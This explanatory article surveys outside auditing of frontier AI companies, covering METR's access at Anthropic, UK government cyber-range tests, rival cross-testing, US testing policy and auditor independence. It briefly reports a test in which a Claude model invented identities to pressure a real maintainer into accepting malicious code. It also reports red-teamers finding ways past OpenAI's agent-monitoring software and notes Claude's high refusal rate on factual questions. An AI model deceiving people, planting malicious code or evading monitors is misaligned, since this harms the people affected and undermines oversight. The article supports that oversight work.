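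In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal tools much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require redactions. Anthropic can therefore limit how much of the evidence others see, even though METR controls its own conclusions.

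### Tests by the British government

Governments can also test models themselves. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range, a simulated computer network for safely practising attacks, imitated a well-protected company, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

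OpenAI's system card had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and the institute considers its results consistent with that rating. The institute's test is much better evidence than a second reading of OpenAI's documents, because the institute set the task and watched the model do it. It also disclosed that OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results show what the models can do under these favourable conditions, but not that an ordinary ChatGPT user could do the same.

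A company also has more reason to play down a danger than to exaggerate it, so outside tests are most valuable when a developer rates its model as safe. The British government says that the institute tests the world's most capable models before release. The minister Chris Elmore repeated this on 3 December in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written exchange in Parliament, but he didn't name the models, so his answer doesn't show whether any developer withheld one from testing. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether the law should require such testing.

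Testing can itself create risks. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of an institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

This type of test would not have caught the problem in Anthropic's August report. The institute can measure how well a model breaks into a network, but the speed of a company's research depends on its staff, computers and unreleased models.

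### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Each company found problems in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, including drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as or better than Claude on many of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more things up.

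The results for GPT-4.1 were especially useful because OpenAI had released it without a system card. Rival companies are also among the few organisations that know enough to design such tests, and they don't need to be paid.

Anthropic and OpenAI are hardly neutral judges of each other's models. Each company benefits if the other's model looks bad, but also has a reason to go easy on a rival that is about to publish findings on its own models. Each also knew its own models better, so its tests may have suited them. The models were already on sale, so any serious flaw had reached users before the exercise began. Neither company opened its internal records to the other. Competitors could hardly do for each other what METR did at Anthropic, since the data Anthropic redacted is what it wants to keep from OpenAI.

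### The American framework

The US government has more power over the companies than METR or the British institute, but the public knows less about how it uses that power. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice.

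By early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a company announces that its model has been through government testing, outsiders have no published standard for judging what that means. They also can't tell whether officials treat every developer alike, which matters when a decision can take a product off the market.

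Officials shouldn't publish a working attack or the questions in a bioweapons test. But without helping an attacker, they could publish which risks they test for, how long the tests take and what happens when a model fails. The British institute described the conditions of its test, including its own mistake, without publishing the details of the attacks.

### AVERI's four levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants a common way to describe how thorough an outside check is. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 with *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper by Brundage and colleagues that proposes four levels of assurance. The levels differ in how much auditors can see and how far they have to take the company's word:

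| Level | What the audit involves | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A limited period of work on particular systems, with some non-public access and some reliance on the company's statements | Limited confidence in specific claims |
| 2 | More access to internal information and staff, covering the organisation as well as its models, with checks on important statements | Moderate confidence in the company's practices |
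| 3 | Deeper access and continuing checks, with little left to the company's word | High confidence |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception | Confidence strong enough for an international treaty |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's autumn assessment falls somewhere between the two. It used eleven weeks of data and interviews, which went well beyond testing a model, but it covered a single question and relied on Anthropic's records. Labeling each audit with its level would help readers who might otherwise assume that every "independent audit" is equally thorough. An agreed level could also clarify vague promises, such as the one six companies made to the White House in September 2026 to use independent external auditors, by specifying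 how much access the auditors should get.

AVERI, which is funded by donors, does not expect a single payer to fund all audits. Developers could pay for them, as companies pay their accountants, and Brundage has suggested that insurers, investors and large customers might insist on audits. The paper also calls for standard contracts that stop companies from narrowing an audit or suppressing its findings, for disclosure of financial ties, and for experiments with other ways to pay.

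### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to report favorably. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

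That is strong evidence that payment and selection matter, although measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI company's research. A central pool would suit AI developers fairly well because they are few and rich, so a compulsory levy would be simple to collect. Random assignment is harder because very few organisations have the expertise.

METR takes no fees from the companies, but it still depends on them in other ways. It acknowledges on its website that developers provide access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It has also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. During the autumn assessment, one team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined the offer, METR disclosed the conflict, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. Evaluators and developers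 will keep recruiting from the same few hundred people in a field this small, so disclosure and waiting periods are more realistic than complete separation.

Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits if customers trust Claude. Its findings would be more convincing if it published the terms of its evaluation and its financial ties to Anthropic.

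A legal right of access would further reduce evaluators' dependence on companies, because they could write blunt reports with much less risk of losing access. The EU code goes partway by promising independent evaluators free access after a model's release.

### Secrecy and the limits of verification

Companies worry that each outsider with access to their secrets makes a leak more likely, and the concern has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information. METR's team at Anthropic now works in the company's offices on its hardware, which keeps most of the data inside the company.

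Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the quality of the auditor's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are careful and which go easy on the company. METR's autumn assessment falls short of this standard, though not by METR's choice.

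Cotra also has a more basic doubt about audits. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI. The companies' claims on this subject are so general that an auditor couldn't clearly confirm or refute them. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. At Anthropic, METR both checked the company's August statement about the speed of its research and made its own estimate.

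Her objection is weaker against narrower claims. A company that relies on software to catch misbehaving AI agents can let outsiders try to get past it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying this at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. An AVERI-style audit could include a return visit to check the fixes.

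### What it would cost

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Even at $500,000 a year for each evaluator, that comes to about $260,000, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every three minutes. Assessing all six members of the Frontier Model Forum twice a year at the same depth would take about six people working full time. The developers' own staff would also spend time answering questions, and higher levels of assurance would need far more people. The expense would be a greater burden for smaller companies, which is one reason to start them at a lower level of assurance.

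Delay is a more serious problem. METR's correction to the August report took almost twelve weeks. If research is moving twice as fast as before, a company makes progress in that time that used to take about 24 weeks. Requiring a full audit before each release would slow down launches, but auditing afterwards means describing models the company has already replaced. Giving evaluators permanent access is the best option available because they don't have to start from nothing each time.

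The Frontier Model Forum has been supportive of third-party assessment but cautious about it. A technical report it published in August 2025 describes such assessment as a way to confirm, challenge or add to a developer's own work, and lets developers decide when they need it. This approach would have allowed everything METR did at Anthropic without requiring other members to arrange similar work.

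Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now plan to have their Standards Authority certify auditors. This could keep out incompetent auditors, but those who need the industry's certificate would have a new reason not to upset the industry. American accountants had a similar arrangement until the energy company Enron's collapse in 2001 discredited it. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors under federal supervision, and listed companies have to pay for it regardless of its findings.
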